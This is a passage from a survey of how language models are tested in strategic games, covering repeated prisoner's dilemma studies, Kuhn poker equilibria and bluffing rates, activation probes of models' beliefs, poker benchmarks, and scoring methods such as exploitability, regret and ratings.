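The models also did not always follow a rule they had correctly named. When they saw the true history and had to give only the next move, GPT-5 was right 82.5% of the time and GPT-5-mini 54.2%. In the cases where they had identified the player correctly, the figures were 89.5% and 70%. Both models ran at a low reasoning setting, so they may be capable of better results.

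These tasks require a model to imitate a player and also to choose a good reply to its opponent. A tester can measure the model's beliefs separately by asking it how likely the opponent is to choose each action, as *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) does.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examined how a model's belief about which opponent it faced and the action it favoured changed during its written reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 played 250 prisoner's dilemma games, 50 against each of five programmed opponents, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt gave a 70% chance of continuing after each round and showed only the latest ten rounds. The researchers cut off the reasoning after each sentence and measured the belief and the favoured action at that point. The table compares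 the results before any reasoning with those at the end.

| Opponent | Correctly identified, before → after | Probability of best action, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Chooses at random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Permanent retaliation | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

The model usually chose well against the random player without identifying it, because defecting is the best response to random play. Defecting is also the best response to the two players that never change, and to the player that retaliates permanently once the model has defected. So a model that defects whenever it is unsure will do well in most of these games without understanding its opponent.

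Reasoning made the model's choices worse against tit-for-tat, where cooperating is best. In 94.6% of the rounds in which the model finally misidentified its opponent, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it.

Some of these mistakes came from ambiguous evidence rather than the model's reasoning. After ten rounds of mutual defection, a tit-for-tat player can't be distinguished from one who always defects. The model can find out which it is facing only by cooperating again, which gives up 1 point in that round. If the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, cooperating from then on earns 0.7 × 3/0.3 = 7 points on average, compared with about 3.3 for continuing to defect. Adapting to an opponent therefore includes choosing moves that reveal how it plays.

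### Cooperation rates and total points

Affonso's 25 models differed widely in how often they cooperated, even within one company. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The 25 models were much more alike in competitive games. An index of their competitiveness, based on games such as auctions, ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38. Affonso also reports that the models came close to the theoretical solution in some of these games.

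An overall cooperation rate also depends on the opponents, which differed among the models Affonso tested. Sixteen models played one another as well as programmed strategies, while the other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only programmed strategies. Each model's cooperation rates after the opponent cooperated and after it defected are more informative. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after defection. For GPT-5 Nano the figures were 2.1% and 1.0%, so hostile opponents do not explain its low overall rate. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), which rewards an opponent for defecting.

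These rates still don't fully identify a strategy. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated only 0.3% of the time after a defection, which Affonso compares to permanent retaliation, but tit-for-tat never cooperates right after a defection either. The two strategies differ only once the opponent starts cooperating again, so distinguishing them requires an opponent that defects and then cooperates, like the one-time defector that Akata's group used.

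Total points are even harder to interpret. The table shows what three simple players earn over ten rounds against three opponents, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Player | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent plays tit-for-tat | Opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Always defects | 50 | 14 | 10 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |

Across all three opponents, the player who always defects scores 74 points, tit-for-tat scores 69, and the player who always cooperates scores 60. Without the opponent who always cooperates, tit-for-tat leads with 39, followed by the cooperator with 30 and the defector with 24. The defector can therefore come first or last depending on the opponents, although it never adapts to them.

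A cooperative model can also lose points without misreading its opponent. If it recognises that the other player will always cooperate but chooses not to take advantage, it earns 30 points instead of 50, the same as if it had not noticed the pattern. Asking it to predict the opponent's next move would show whether it noticed, but a model that predicts correctly may still fail to use the prediction, as GPT-4 did in Battle of the Sexes. The tester can check whether the model uses its predictions by having it play rock-paper-scissors against the copying opponent. That game is zero-sum, so the model has little reason to pass up a win out of generosity.

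## Hidden-information games: testing inference and bluffing

In a repeated game, an opponent's earlier moves are evidence about how it will play next. In poker or Werewolf, a move can also be evidence about something only the opponent can see, such as a card or a secret role. A good player works out what its opponents' moves imply and considers what its own moves reveal.

Bayes' rule is the correct way to revise a belief. A player multiplies the probability of each possibility by how likely the observed move would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak card, and bets 90% of the time with a strong one and 30% with a weak one. After a bet, the two products are 0.45 and 0.15, so the chance of a strong card rises from 50% to 75%. If the opponent bet equally often with both cards, a bet would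 be no evidence about which one they hold. The correct belief therefore depends on the opponent's strategy as well as the cards.

### Bluffing in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough to solve by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put 1 chip in the pot and receive one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player can check or bet 1 chip. After a bet, the second player can call by adding 1 chip, or fold and give up the pot. After a check, the second player can also check, which ends the hand, or bet 1 chip. If the second player bets, the first player can call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

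Suppose the second player holds the queen and faces a bet. The pot now contains 3 chips, so calling risks 1 to win 3. If the bettor holds the jack with probability *q*, calling earns 3*q* − (1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 1 more than folding, which is zero when *q* is one quarter. Before the bet, the second player knows the first is equally likely to have the jack or the king. If the first player bets the king three times as often as the jack, then by Bayes' rule a quarter of the bets are bluffs.

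Any other ratio would be unstable. If the first player bluffed more often, an opponent holding the queen should always call, and bluffing would lose chips. If the first player bluffed less often, that opponent should always fold, and the first player would gain chips by bluffing more.

The jack's payoffs determine how often a player with the queen should call. A first player who checks with the jack always loses 1 chip. Bluffing loses 2 chips if the other player calls and wins 1 if the other player folds, so it does as well as checking when the other player folds one time in three. The other player has the king half the time and always calls with it, so they must fold the queen two-thirds of the time and call with it one-third of the time.

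The same reasoning gives the rest of the equilibrium. In the table, *b* is the first player's probability of betting with the jack.

| Card | First player's opening move | First player's reply to a bet after checking | Second player's reply to a bet | Second player's move after a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bets with probability *b* | Folds | Folds | Bets 1/3 of the time |
| Queen | Checks | Calls with probability *b* + 1/3 | Calls 1/3 of the time | Checks |
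| King | Bets with probability 3*b* | Calls | Calls | Bets |

The first player averages −1 chip with the jack, −1/3 with the queen and +7/6 with the king. The three cards are equally likely, so the value of the game to the first player is −1/18 of a chip per hand. Moving first is a disadvantage here because the second player sees the first player's move before choosing.

Any value of *b* from 0 to 1/3 gives an equilibrium. At 0, the first player never bets with any card, so a tester who marked a model down for never bluffing from this seat could be penalising equilibrium play. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, which includes bluffing with the jack a third of the time, so the second seat is a clearer test of bluffing.

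Since the solution is well known, the tester should also change the stakes. If each player puts in 2 chips at the start and the bet stays at 1, a caller risks 1 to win 5, so one bet in six should be a bluff instead of one in four.

### How many hands a test needs

One hand cannot show how often a player bluffs, and estimating a player's average winnings precisely takes many hands. When both players follow the equilibrium, the result of a hand has a standard deviation of about 1.2 chips. After 100 hands, the 95% margin of error on a player's average is about 0.23 chips, four times the value of the game. It takes about 1,700 hands to reduce the margin to the value of the game, 1/18 of a chip.

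Even then, chip results can fail to reveal a mistake. A second player loses nothing by never bluffing against a first player who sticks to the equilibrium, because the second player averages −1 with the jack whether they bluff or not. But a first player who notices can raise their own average from −1/18 to +1/18 by folding the queen to every bet and always betting the king.

Counting decisions takes much less data. If the tester deals the model the jack every time and has the first player check, about 85 separate replies are enough to estimate the bluffing rate to within 10 percentage points.

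Luck matters far more in no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players combine two private cards with up to five shared ones and can bet as much as they have. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) offers a strong poker program as a standard opponent for the two-player version. *PokerSkill* (2026), which gives language models a library of poker skills, tested them against that program for at least 5,000 hands each, with a statistical correction for luck. GPT-5.5 cost about $0.30 per hand, or around $1,500 for 5,000 hands.

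### Separating beliefs from actions

*LLMs as Strategic Agents* (2025) divides strategic thinking into beliefs, evaluation of options, and the final choice. In a small game, a tester can directly compare a model's belief with its choice.

Suppose the opponent in Kuhn poker bluffs too much, so that 40% of its bets come from the jack. A model holding the queen should call, which earns 4 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.6 chips more than folding. If the model folds after estimating a 10% chance of a bluff, its estimate is wrong, but folding is consistent with that estimate. If it correctly estimates 40% and still folds, the error is in its choice of action.

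Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, tested inference in two-player poker. They compared 1,084 beliefs that Llama 3.1 70B stated about its opponent's hand with two calculations, one based only on the cards the model could see and the other also on how the opponent had bet. The model's beliefs were slightly but consistently closer to the first, so it learned too little from the betting. It also gave too little weight to how common each kind of hand is.

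### Reading beliefs from a model's activations

A model may have information that it doesn't report when asked. Jan Sobotka, Mustafa Karabag and Ufuk Topcu looked for such information in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* They used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, and three kinds of game:

- In repeated two-action games, the model saw the payoffs and all earlier moves but not the fixed probabilities with which its opponent chose.
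- In a larger version of Kuhn poker, three models played with 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting.
- In The Chameleon, all but one of four players knew a secret word. Each gave a one-word clue, and the group then voted on who didn't know the word.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of these activations to predict something, such as the opponent's card. Sobotka and colleagues chose the weights using games in which they knew the answer, then tested the probe on new games. They read the activations just before the model chose its action and called the probe's predictions internal beliefs. For comparison, they asked the model the same questions in words.

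The internal beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones for four of the five things tested: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of a zero-sum game, an opponent's card and the chameleon's identity. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers couldn't train an ordinary probe and instead compared the activations with the model's own representations of the possible words.

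The internal beliefs became less reliable as games went on. In one prompt, the opponent was one of two types, which played A either 28% or 63% of the time. Each time it played A, the odds in favour of the second type should have risen by a factor of 0.63/0.28 = 2.25, which takes an even chance to 69%. The correlation between the actual changes in belief and these ideal changes fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 of the two-action games, and by the third turn of poker and The Chameleon. Llama's later changes in the two-action games were usually in the right direction but too small. In poker and The Chameleon, the ideal changes were based on the models' own probabilities of making each move, so those results show inconsistency more than error.

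The models' beliefs also became less accurate when they had to combine several steps. Probes on the larger models identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time when the two possible types differed only in how often they played each action. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type also behaved differently in red and blue rounds. In the hardest version, the models had to work out each type's equilibrium strategy from its payoffs, and some results were close to chance.

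However, in a separate run of the hardest version, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time and Qwen 86%, more often than in the easier versions. The models may have responded directly to the payoffs and past moves without identifying the opponent's type. Poor accuracy in identifying opponents is therefore not enough to explain poor play.

### From belief to action

Sobotka and colleagues then calculated what the models would have earned in 1,000 two-action games if they had always chosen the best response to their internal belief about the opponent. Choosing this way would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of the games.

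That figure may overstate the failure because it counts every improvement, however small. The comparison is with the model's full set of action probabilities, so even a model that chose the right action 99% of the time would count as having room to improve. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama achieved 34.4% of the possible gain over choosing at random, and acting on its internal belief would have given it 96.2% of the remaining gain.

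Part of this loss came from a bias towards the letter A rather than from strategy. The models often gave the best response a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but much less when it was labelled B. The bias towards A remained when the researchers listed B first. A tester who always used the same letters could mistake this bias for a failure to use beliefs.

The prompts also told the models to reply with only a letter. Written reasoning might have helped them act on the information they had. In a prisoner's dilemma study by Das, Dube and a co-author, the model's belief about its opponent tended to change before its preferred action did. Against an opponent that always cooperated, the belief typically settled 40% of the way through the reasoning, while the choice settled only near the end.

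### What a linear probe can and cannot show

A successful linear probe shows that a simple calculation can recover the information from the model's activations, but not that the model worked the information out or used it.

To check whether the models had worked this information out themselves, Sobotka and colleagues trained a similar predictor on the raw facts in the prompt, such as the payoffs and past moves. It did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or the opponent's type, so the models had done some inference in those cases. But it was nearly as good as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which mostly requires counting past moves. The 95% result used that estimate, so it shows that the models failed to use a simple count. That is a real weakness, but not evidence of a sophisticated hidden belief.

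The comparison with stated beliefs is also uneven. In the two-action games, the researchers fitted each probe on about 2,600 games with known answers, while the models answered without such training. Some of the probe's advantage may come from learning to turn the model's activations into well-calibrated probabilities.

A linear probe may fail because it is too simple to detect information that is present. The researchers therefore repeated the test of opponent types with a small neural network, which can detect more complicated patterns. Its accuracy fell in the same way as the tasks became harder, so the decline was not just a limit of linear probes.

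To test whether a model uses this information, the researchers added the probe's weights to the model's activations, pushing it towards a different belief about its opponent. In the two-action games, this moved the model's choices towards those it would make with the new belief in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was close to chance. The probe's direction therefore has some effect on actions, but the model may also rely on other representations of the same information. Writing the internal belief into the prompt changed the models' choices much more, but did not reliably increase their payoffs.

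Outsiders cannot access the activations of the leading closed models, so the researchers could test only stated beliefs in GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5 and Sonnet, which could reason in writing first, stated much more accurate beliefs in most of the tests and showed little preference for particular letters. Their belief changes also drifted away from Bayes' rule, but more slowly.

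Of the three models, the researchers compared payoffs with best responses to stated beliefs only for GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without written reasoning. Acting on its stated beliefs would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games, so the large gap between beliefs and actions in older open models should not be assumed to exist in the best current ones, especially when they can reason before answering. In games with three actions, however, the share rose to 28.1%.

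### Inferring beliefs from choices

Whether a bluff works depends on what the opponent concludes from it, so a bluffer has to reason about the opponent's beliefs. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tried to detect such reasoning from choices alone. They compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of language models, treating each run as a separate participant.

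One of the two games was a version of the inspection game. The participant played an employee choosing whether to work or shirk, and a program played an employer choosing whether to inspect. The program estimated what the employee expected it to do. Over 150 rounds, the employee could do well by considering how its choices would affect the program's later ones.

For each group, the researchers compared several mathematical models of the participants' choices. In the simplest, players repeat whatever has worked well. In another, players predict the opponent's next move from its past moves. In the most complex, they also consider how the opponent will react to their own moves. This model fitted the human choices best.

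GPT-5 earned an average of 26.6 points per round, about the same as people. GPT-4.1 earned 18.5, but 27.8 when prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing. The same instruction raised DeepSeek's average from 18.0 to 25.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 14.2 to 22.4.

Sohail and colleagues attribute these gains to better reasoning about the opponent, but better predictions can't explain all of the improvement. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's moves better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than guessing and Gemini's were worse, yet both models earned far more than before. Groups that switched actions more often also tended to earn more, so the instruction may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive, which the points alone would not have shown.

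The other game was rock-paper-scissors with the moves relabelled as letters. Participants played 40 rounds against each of three programs that reasoned to different depths. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and did better than the human group. This is good evidence that it can adapt to an opponent that is trying to predict it, but the comparison with people is not entirely fair because they had three seconds for each choice, while GPT-5 could reason before answering.

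Researchers can fit a behavioral model to any language model's choices, even if they can't see its activations. But different ways of thinking can lead to the same choices, so a good fit shows only that the language model behaved as if it held certain beliefs.

### What full poker adds

Full poker combines reading hands, estimating odds, judging opponents and choosing bets, and involves a lot of luck. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) tried to score these skills separately. Seven models played 50 20-hand tournaments of no-limit Texas hold'em at the same table. Each model then received nine scores from 0 to 1, for skills such as bet sizing, bluffing and reading opponents.

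| Model | Chips won or lost | Tournaments won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +15,730 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | +3,705 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −937 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −1,060 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2,095 | 4 |
| Qwen3-max | −2,785 | 7 |
| Kimi K2 | −12,558 | 3 |

Only the top and bottom results clearly differ from breaking even. Claude's 95% interval is a gain of 6,720 to 26,351 chips, and Kimi's is entirely below zero. The other five models' gains or losses could be due to luck.

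Claude came only fifth on the average of the nine skill scores, at 0.575, while Grok was first at 0.614. Singla and colleagues conclude that rankings based on a single number misrepresent the models. But the mismatch could equally mean that the skill scores measure the wrong things or weight them wrongly. With only seven models, the two rankings are also compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one.

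The bluffing score shows how hard it is to measure a skill this way. It counts a bet as a bluff if the player had less than a 35% chance of winning the hand at that point. The largest part of the score is the share of bluffs that made every opponent fold. Another part depends on whether a language model, after reading the player's written reasoning, judged that the player knew its hand was weak. Grok had the highest score, 0.83, but it had made only six bluffs, four of which worked, and the researchers' own standard for a reliable score is at least 20 bluffs.

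Rewarding successful bluffs can also favour the wrong strategy. In the Kuhn poker equilibrium, only one bluff in three succeeds. A player whose bluffs almost always work is probably bluffing too rarely, because opponents who fold that often would also lose chips to extra bluffs.

The poker results in Game Arena give a clearer ranking. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues sorted ten models into three tiers, with GPT-5.2 well ahead of the rest. GPT-5 mini lost 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands, a big blind being the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. In two-player poker, someone who folded every hand would lose only about 75. GPT-5 mini's larger loss suggests a problem more basic than poor bluffing, such as misjudging the strength of its cards.

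### Poker with a solver

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, looked for such problems in models' written reasoning. They tested eight models, the newest from 2025, against conventional poker programs. The games were Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes and Leduc hold'em, a simpler game with a six-card deck. Each pair played 50 deals, then replayed them with the seats swapped to reduce the effect of lucky cards.

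All eight models lost to the programs designed to approximate an equilibrium. In Leduc hold'em, the losses over 100 games ranged from 8 chips for GPT-4o and o4-mini to 114 for the small Qwen2.5 3B. A single game can be worth up to 14 chips, so the two smallest losses may be due entirely to luck. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini beat two programs that were not designed to approximate an equilibrium.

The researchers found three recurring faults in the models' reasoning. The models relied on rules of thumb instead of calculating. They also got facts wrong, such as when GPT-4o called a king and a ten weak, although that hand had about a 60% chance of winning. Finally, they sometimes acted against their own conclusions. For example, Qwen2.5 3B reasoned correctly that it should fold a three and a ten, but then it raised.

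GPT-4.1 mini rated samples of the reasoning from 0 to 2 for each fault, where 2 is best. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 7B to imitate expert reasoning and to choose the same moves as a solver, a program that calculates near-equilibrium play. The table shows the results in Leduc hold'em.

| Model | Principled reasoning | Correct facts | Action matches reasoning | Chips against equilibrium program |
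|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 | −68.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B after training | 1.93 | 1.06 | 1.86 | −34 |
| o4-mini | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.85 | −8 |

Training made the model sound more like an expert than o4-mini did, but it still got many more facts wrong and lost more chips. Acting against its own reasoning was never its main problem. In poker, a tester should check whether a model has its facts right before blaming its poor play on a gap between belief and action. The ratings are rough, since they come from 20 samples per model and the judge was one of the models tested.

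Dai and colleagues then trained the same Qwen model to call a solver during play, in a system named ToolPoker. The model's losses to the equilibrium programs shrank to 3 chips in Leduc hold'em and 5 in Texas hold'em, and its reasoning received almost perfect ratings. This is a good way to build a poker player, but the chip results now mostly show that the model can call the solver correctly and follow the answer. They no longer measure its own ability to infer hidden cards or choose when to bluff.

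The models in *PokerSkill* had no solver, but their good play could still have come from the skill library they were given. The study therefore also tested the library without a language model, using a fixed rule to choose among the actions the library allowed. The difference between that result and the full system's shows how much the language model adds.

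## Choosing opponents and turning play into a score

GPT-4o lost to poker programs that approximate an equilibrium and beat two that do not, so the choice of opponent alone could have made it look weak or strong. The scoring method can matter just as much. Both effects appear even in a game with two actions per player.

### What each opponent reveals

In the zero-sum game from the section on simultaneous games, Top gives the row player 3 against Left and −1 against Right, and Bottom gives −2 against Left and 1 against Right. In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top 3/7 of the time and the column player chooses Left 2/7 of the time. The table shows the row player's average payoff per round. The opponent in the table's last column knows the row player's probabilities but not its next move, and plays the best response to those probabilities.

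| Row player's strategy | Against always Left | Against an even mix | Against the equilibrium mix | Against a best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mix | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Even mix | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Always Top | 3 | 1 | 0.14 | −1 |
| Always Bottom | −2 | −0.50 | 0.14 | −2 |

Against an opponent who always plays Left, the best response, Top, earns 3 per round and the equilibrium mix only 1/7. But a player who always chooses Top loses 1 per round once the opponent notices and responds. *StratFormer* (2026), a study of programs that adapt to their opponents, describes the same trade-off between equilibrium play, which is safe but can miss gains against a weak player, and a best response, which can be exploited if the player has misjudged the opponent.

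Always Left is a scripted opponent, like tit-for-tat. The tester knows its strategy, so they can calculate the best response and repeat the test exactly. Scripts therefore suit tests of a single ability, such as noticing a pattern. But *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that fixed opponents can reward brittle players, which exploit one opponent's quirks but have serious weaknesses of their own. Always Top does best in the first two columns, and a model could choose it just because 3 is the largest number. Adding a script that always plays Right would expose such a model, because Bottom is the better choice against that script.

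In this game, every strategy averages 1/7 against a solver that plays the equilibrium, because the solver's mix makes Top and Bottom equally good. Scores against it therefore can't distinguish between any two players. A player scores worse against a solver only by taking actions that are worse than the best response to the solver's play, such as folding a king in Kuhn poker. Full poker offers many chances to make such mistakes. Losing to a solver is therefore good evidence of bad decisions, but breaking even doesn't show that a model mixes well.

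Other models are convenient opponents that can adapt during play, but their faults affect the result. Copies of one model also share habits. *Rationality Check!* had copies play one another. In a game that rewards a group for all choosing high effort, models did much better than people because they kept choosing the same high values. This may show only that the copies had the same default, since most of the models failed to coordinate in Battle of the Sexes, where the best plan is to take turns.

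Human opponents matter most if the model will deal with people, who often depart from equilibrium. At the highest prize in Foster's matching game, a column player gets the base prize for a match and twice that for a mismatch. In the earlier human experiment, 96% of row players chose Top in the equivalent game. Against them, always choosing Right earns an average of 1.96 times the base prize, while the equilibrium mix earns about 1.85 times. A tester can therefore score one-shot choices against recorded human data without recruiting anyone. In a repeated game, people would react to the model, so the tester needs live players. Differences in players' expectations probably explain why chess players stopped so much earlier in one centipede experiment than in another.

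*Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) presents a software library for comparing opponents. The library can match a language model with a random player, a rule-based program, a program trained by trial and error, a person, another model or a copy of itself. It records payoffs and illegal moves, and the planned measures include the share of moves that match optimal or equilibrium play.

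However, the results they report mainly concern the reasons that models gave for their moves. They sorted these reasons by keyword, counting "block" and "prevent" as blocking, and "opponent" and "their move" as reasoning about the opponent. By this measure, Kimi K2 reasoned almost entirely about its opponent in Kuhn poker and the prisoner's dilemma. But a model that wrongly predicts "my opponent will fold" gets the same label as one that predicts correctly, so the labels are weak evidence of how well a model plays.

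### Agreement with equilibrium

The simplest score is how closely a model's choices match an equilibrium. *Rationality Check!* uses it for an auction, a number-guessing contest, and one-shot and repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The score is the rate of defection in the prisoner's dilemma and the share of tokens that players keep for themselves in the public goods game. Across the games, text-bison, an older Google model, averaged 0.78, compared with 0.72 for people and 0.36 for the smallest model. The study had no human data for the auction, so the human average may cover fewer games.

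Most models, including GPT-4, scored below people, and the study concludes that games are too complex for most of them. But it also scored four other games, including an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, by how close the players came to the highest possible payoffs, and almost all the models beat people on those. A tendency to cooperate would lower agreement with equilibrium and raise payoffs, so these results don't show that the models were confused. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two copies of a model that cooperate for ten rounds earn 30 points each but score zero for agreement with equilibrium, while two that always defect earn 10 each and get full marks.

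Agreement with equilibrium becomes ambiguous when a game has several equilibria. The quality game with a right to cancel has three: the provider chooses High and the customer buys, the provider chooses Low and the customer refuses, or each player tosses a fair coin. Every action therefore agrees with some equilibrium. But if the provider chooses High, expecting a sale, and the customer refuses, expecting Low, their pair of choices is not an equilibrium. The provider gets 0 and the customer 1, and either could have gained 1 by switching alone.

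*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) instead measures the distance between the players' action frequencies and the nearest equilibrium. This avoids choosing a target, but it ignores how the two players' choices fit together. Suppose one pair alternates between High with a sale and Low without one, and each player earns 1.5 points per round. Another pair always mismatches, alternating between High without a sale and Low with one, and each player earns 0.5. All four players use each action half the time, so both pairs are at distance zero from the coin-tossing equilibrium. The paper warns that play can match equilibrium frequencies and still be exploitable from round to round.

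### Regret and exploitability

Regret is how much more a player would have earned by making the best available choice. Against an opponent who always plays Left, the equilibrium mix has an average regret of 3 − 1/7, or about 2.86 points per round, while always playing Top has none.

In a repeated game, the tester has to allow for the opponent's reactions when calculating regret. With the payoffs above, a player who always cooperates with tit-for-tat earns 30 points in ten rounds. The best possible plan earns 32, so the regret is 2. A tester who assumed that the opponent's moves would have stayed the same would put the regret at 20, because defecting every time would then have earned 50, but tit-for-tat would have retaliated.

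Exploitability is the sum of the players' regrets, each measured against the other player's strategy. If both players in the two-by-two game mix evenly, the row player averages 0.25. The row player could gain 0.75 by switching to Top, which would raise that average to 1. The column player could gain 0.25 by switching to Right, which would cut the row player's average to 0. The exploitability is the sum of these two gains, which is 1.

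Studies report this quantity on different scales. *StratFormer* and *Modular Discovery* divide the total by the number of players, which gives 0.5 here. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides it by twice the payoff range. The range in this game is 3 − (−2) = 5, so the result is 1/10 = 0.10. The models in that study had to state both players' probabilities in newly generated zero-sum games and passed if the result was below 0.10, so answering with two even mixes in this game would just fail.

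That pass line is more lenient than it looks, because total exploitability in a zero-sum game can't exceed the payoff range, so the worst possible score is 0.5 rather than 1. Nie and colleagues also tested a simple rule that picks the single action with the best worst case. It passed 72% of the two-by-two games and 74% of the three-by-three games. The rule finds an exact equilibrium in only about two-thirds of random two-by-two games and three-tenths of random three-by-three games, so many of its passes in the larger games were close to an equilibrium but not exact. Playing every action with equal probability passed 18% of the two-by-two games. Before any extra training, the language model passed 34%, less than half the simple rule's 72%.

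The main success rates also count the best of four answers. After training on smaller games, the model passed 61% of five-by-five games by this standard but 33% on its first answer, which is closer to what a user would get from one request. Scores also depend on the size of the game. In one set of random games with 20 actions per player, choosing every action with equal probability passed every time.

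Unlike distance from equilibrium, exploitability doesn't require the tester to choose among several equilibria, and it weights errors by how much an opponent can gain from them. In the two-by-two game, playing Top ten percentage points too often lets an opponent gain 0.2 points per round, while playing it ten percentage points too rarely lets the opponent gain 0.5, even though both errors are the same distance from equilibrium. Nie and colleagues also prove that if no payoff changes by more than some amount, the exploitability of fixed strategies changes by at most twice that amount. An equilibrium can change greatly after a tiny change in the payoffs.

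But play with zero exploitability can still lead to a poor result, such as Low with no sale in the quality game. Exploitability also doesn't measure how well a player takes advantage of a weak opponent.

Measuring a model's exploitability requires knowing its whole strategy, not just the moves it made. The test game in *StratFormer* has 936 information sets, each a group of situations that the player to move cannot tell apart. Collecting 40 replies at each would take 37,440 calls to a model.

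Too few replies make good play look exploitable. If a tester estimates a perfect row player's mix from 100 replies, chance alone will make the player appear exploitable for about 0.14 points per round on average, which is as large as the value of the game. To avoid this, the tester can use half the replies to find the best response and the other half to measure how much that response gains.

### Win rates and ratings

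A win rate is easy to understand, but it ignores the size of wins and losses. If a card player wins 1 chip in 80% of hands and loses 10 in the rest, they lose an average of 1.2 chips per hand. When Shadarevian and colleagues ranked their models by wins instead of chips, the order changed somewhat, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77.

Ratings combine the results of many pairings. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that player *i* beats player *j* is

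1/(1 + exp(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))),

where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are their ratings. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every rating leaves every prediction unchanged. The zero point is therefore a convention, often the average of the field. Suppose three models have ratings of 2, 1 and −3. If the weakest leaves and the tester resets the average to zero, the others have ratings of 0.5 and −0.5. The second model has gone from above average to below average without playing any differently.

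Keeping one unchanging program in every tournament gives the scale a fixed reference point, but the ranking can still depend on who else is playing. In a rock-paper-scissors tournament with four players who always choose rock, one who always chooses paper and one who always chooses scissors, the paper player wins four of its five matches. If three of the rock players switch to scissors, it wins only one. A player who picks among the three moves at random with equal probability would break even on average in both tournaments, although it is the only one that nobody can exploit. A rating predicts results best against opponents similar to those who produced it.

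### Fitting a model of behaviour

Some researchers summarise play by fitting a mathematical model to the choices. In the quantal response model, better actions are likelier but not certain. The probability of action *a* is

*P*(*a*) = exp(λ*u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ*u*(*b*)),

where *u*(*a*) is the action's expected payoff, the sum covers every available action *b*, and λ measures how sharply choices follow payoffs. At λ = 0, every action is equally likely. As λ grows, the player chooses the best action almost every time. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player responds in this way to the others' actual, imperfect play.

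Against a column player who mixes evenly, Top is worth 1 and Bottom −0.5, a difference of 1.5. The formula then gives *P*(Top) = 1/(1 + exp(−1.5λ)). A model that chooses Top 82% of the time has a fitted λ of about 1.

If every payoff is ten times as large, the difference becomes 15, and if the model still chooses the better action 82% of the time, the fitted λ falls to about 0.1, a tenth of its earlier value. Foster's results suggest that behaviour may change very little, since a tenfold increase in prizes moved no model's average share by more than 4.4 percentage points. Even if a model's share for the better action rose from 70% to 74.4%, its fitted λ would fall to about an eighth of its earlier value.

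A tester can solve this problem by dividing payoffs by their range before using the formula, as Zhang and Sarkar did when they generated opponents' moves. But adding one action with a very low payoff then widens the range and changes λ, even if nobody chooses that action.

The fit also depends on using the right payoffs. Suppose a model cooperates in every one-shot prisoner's dilemma because its choices give weight to the other player's points. If λ can't be negative, the formula never makes defection less likely than cooperation, so the best fit is λ = 0. That value describes a player who picks either move with equal probability, even though this model always cooperates.

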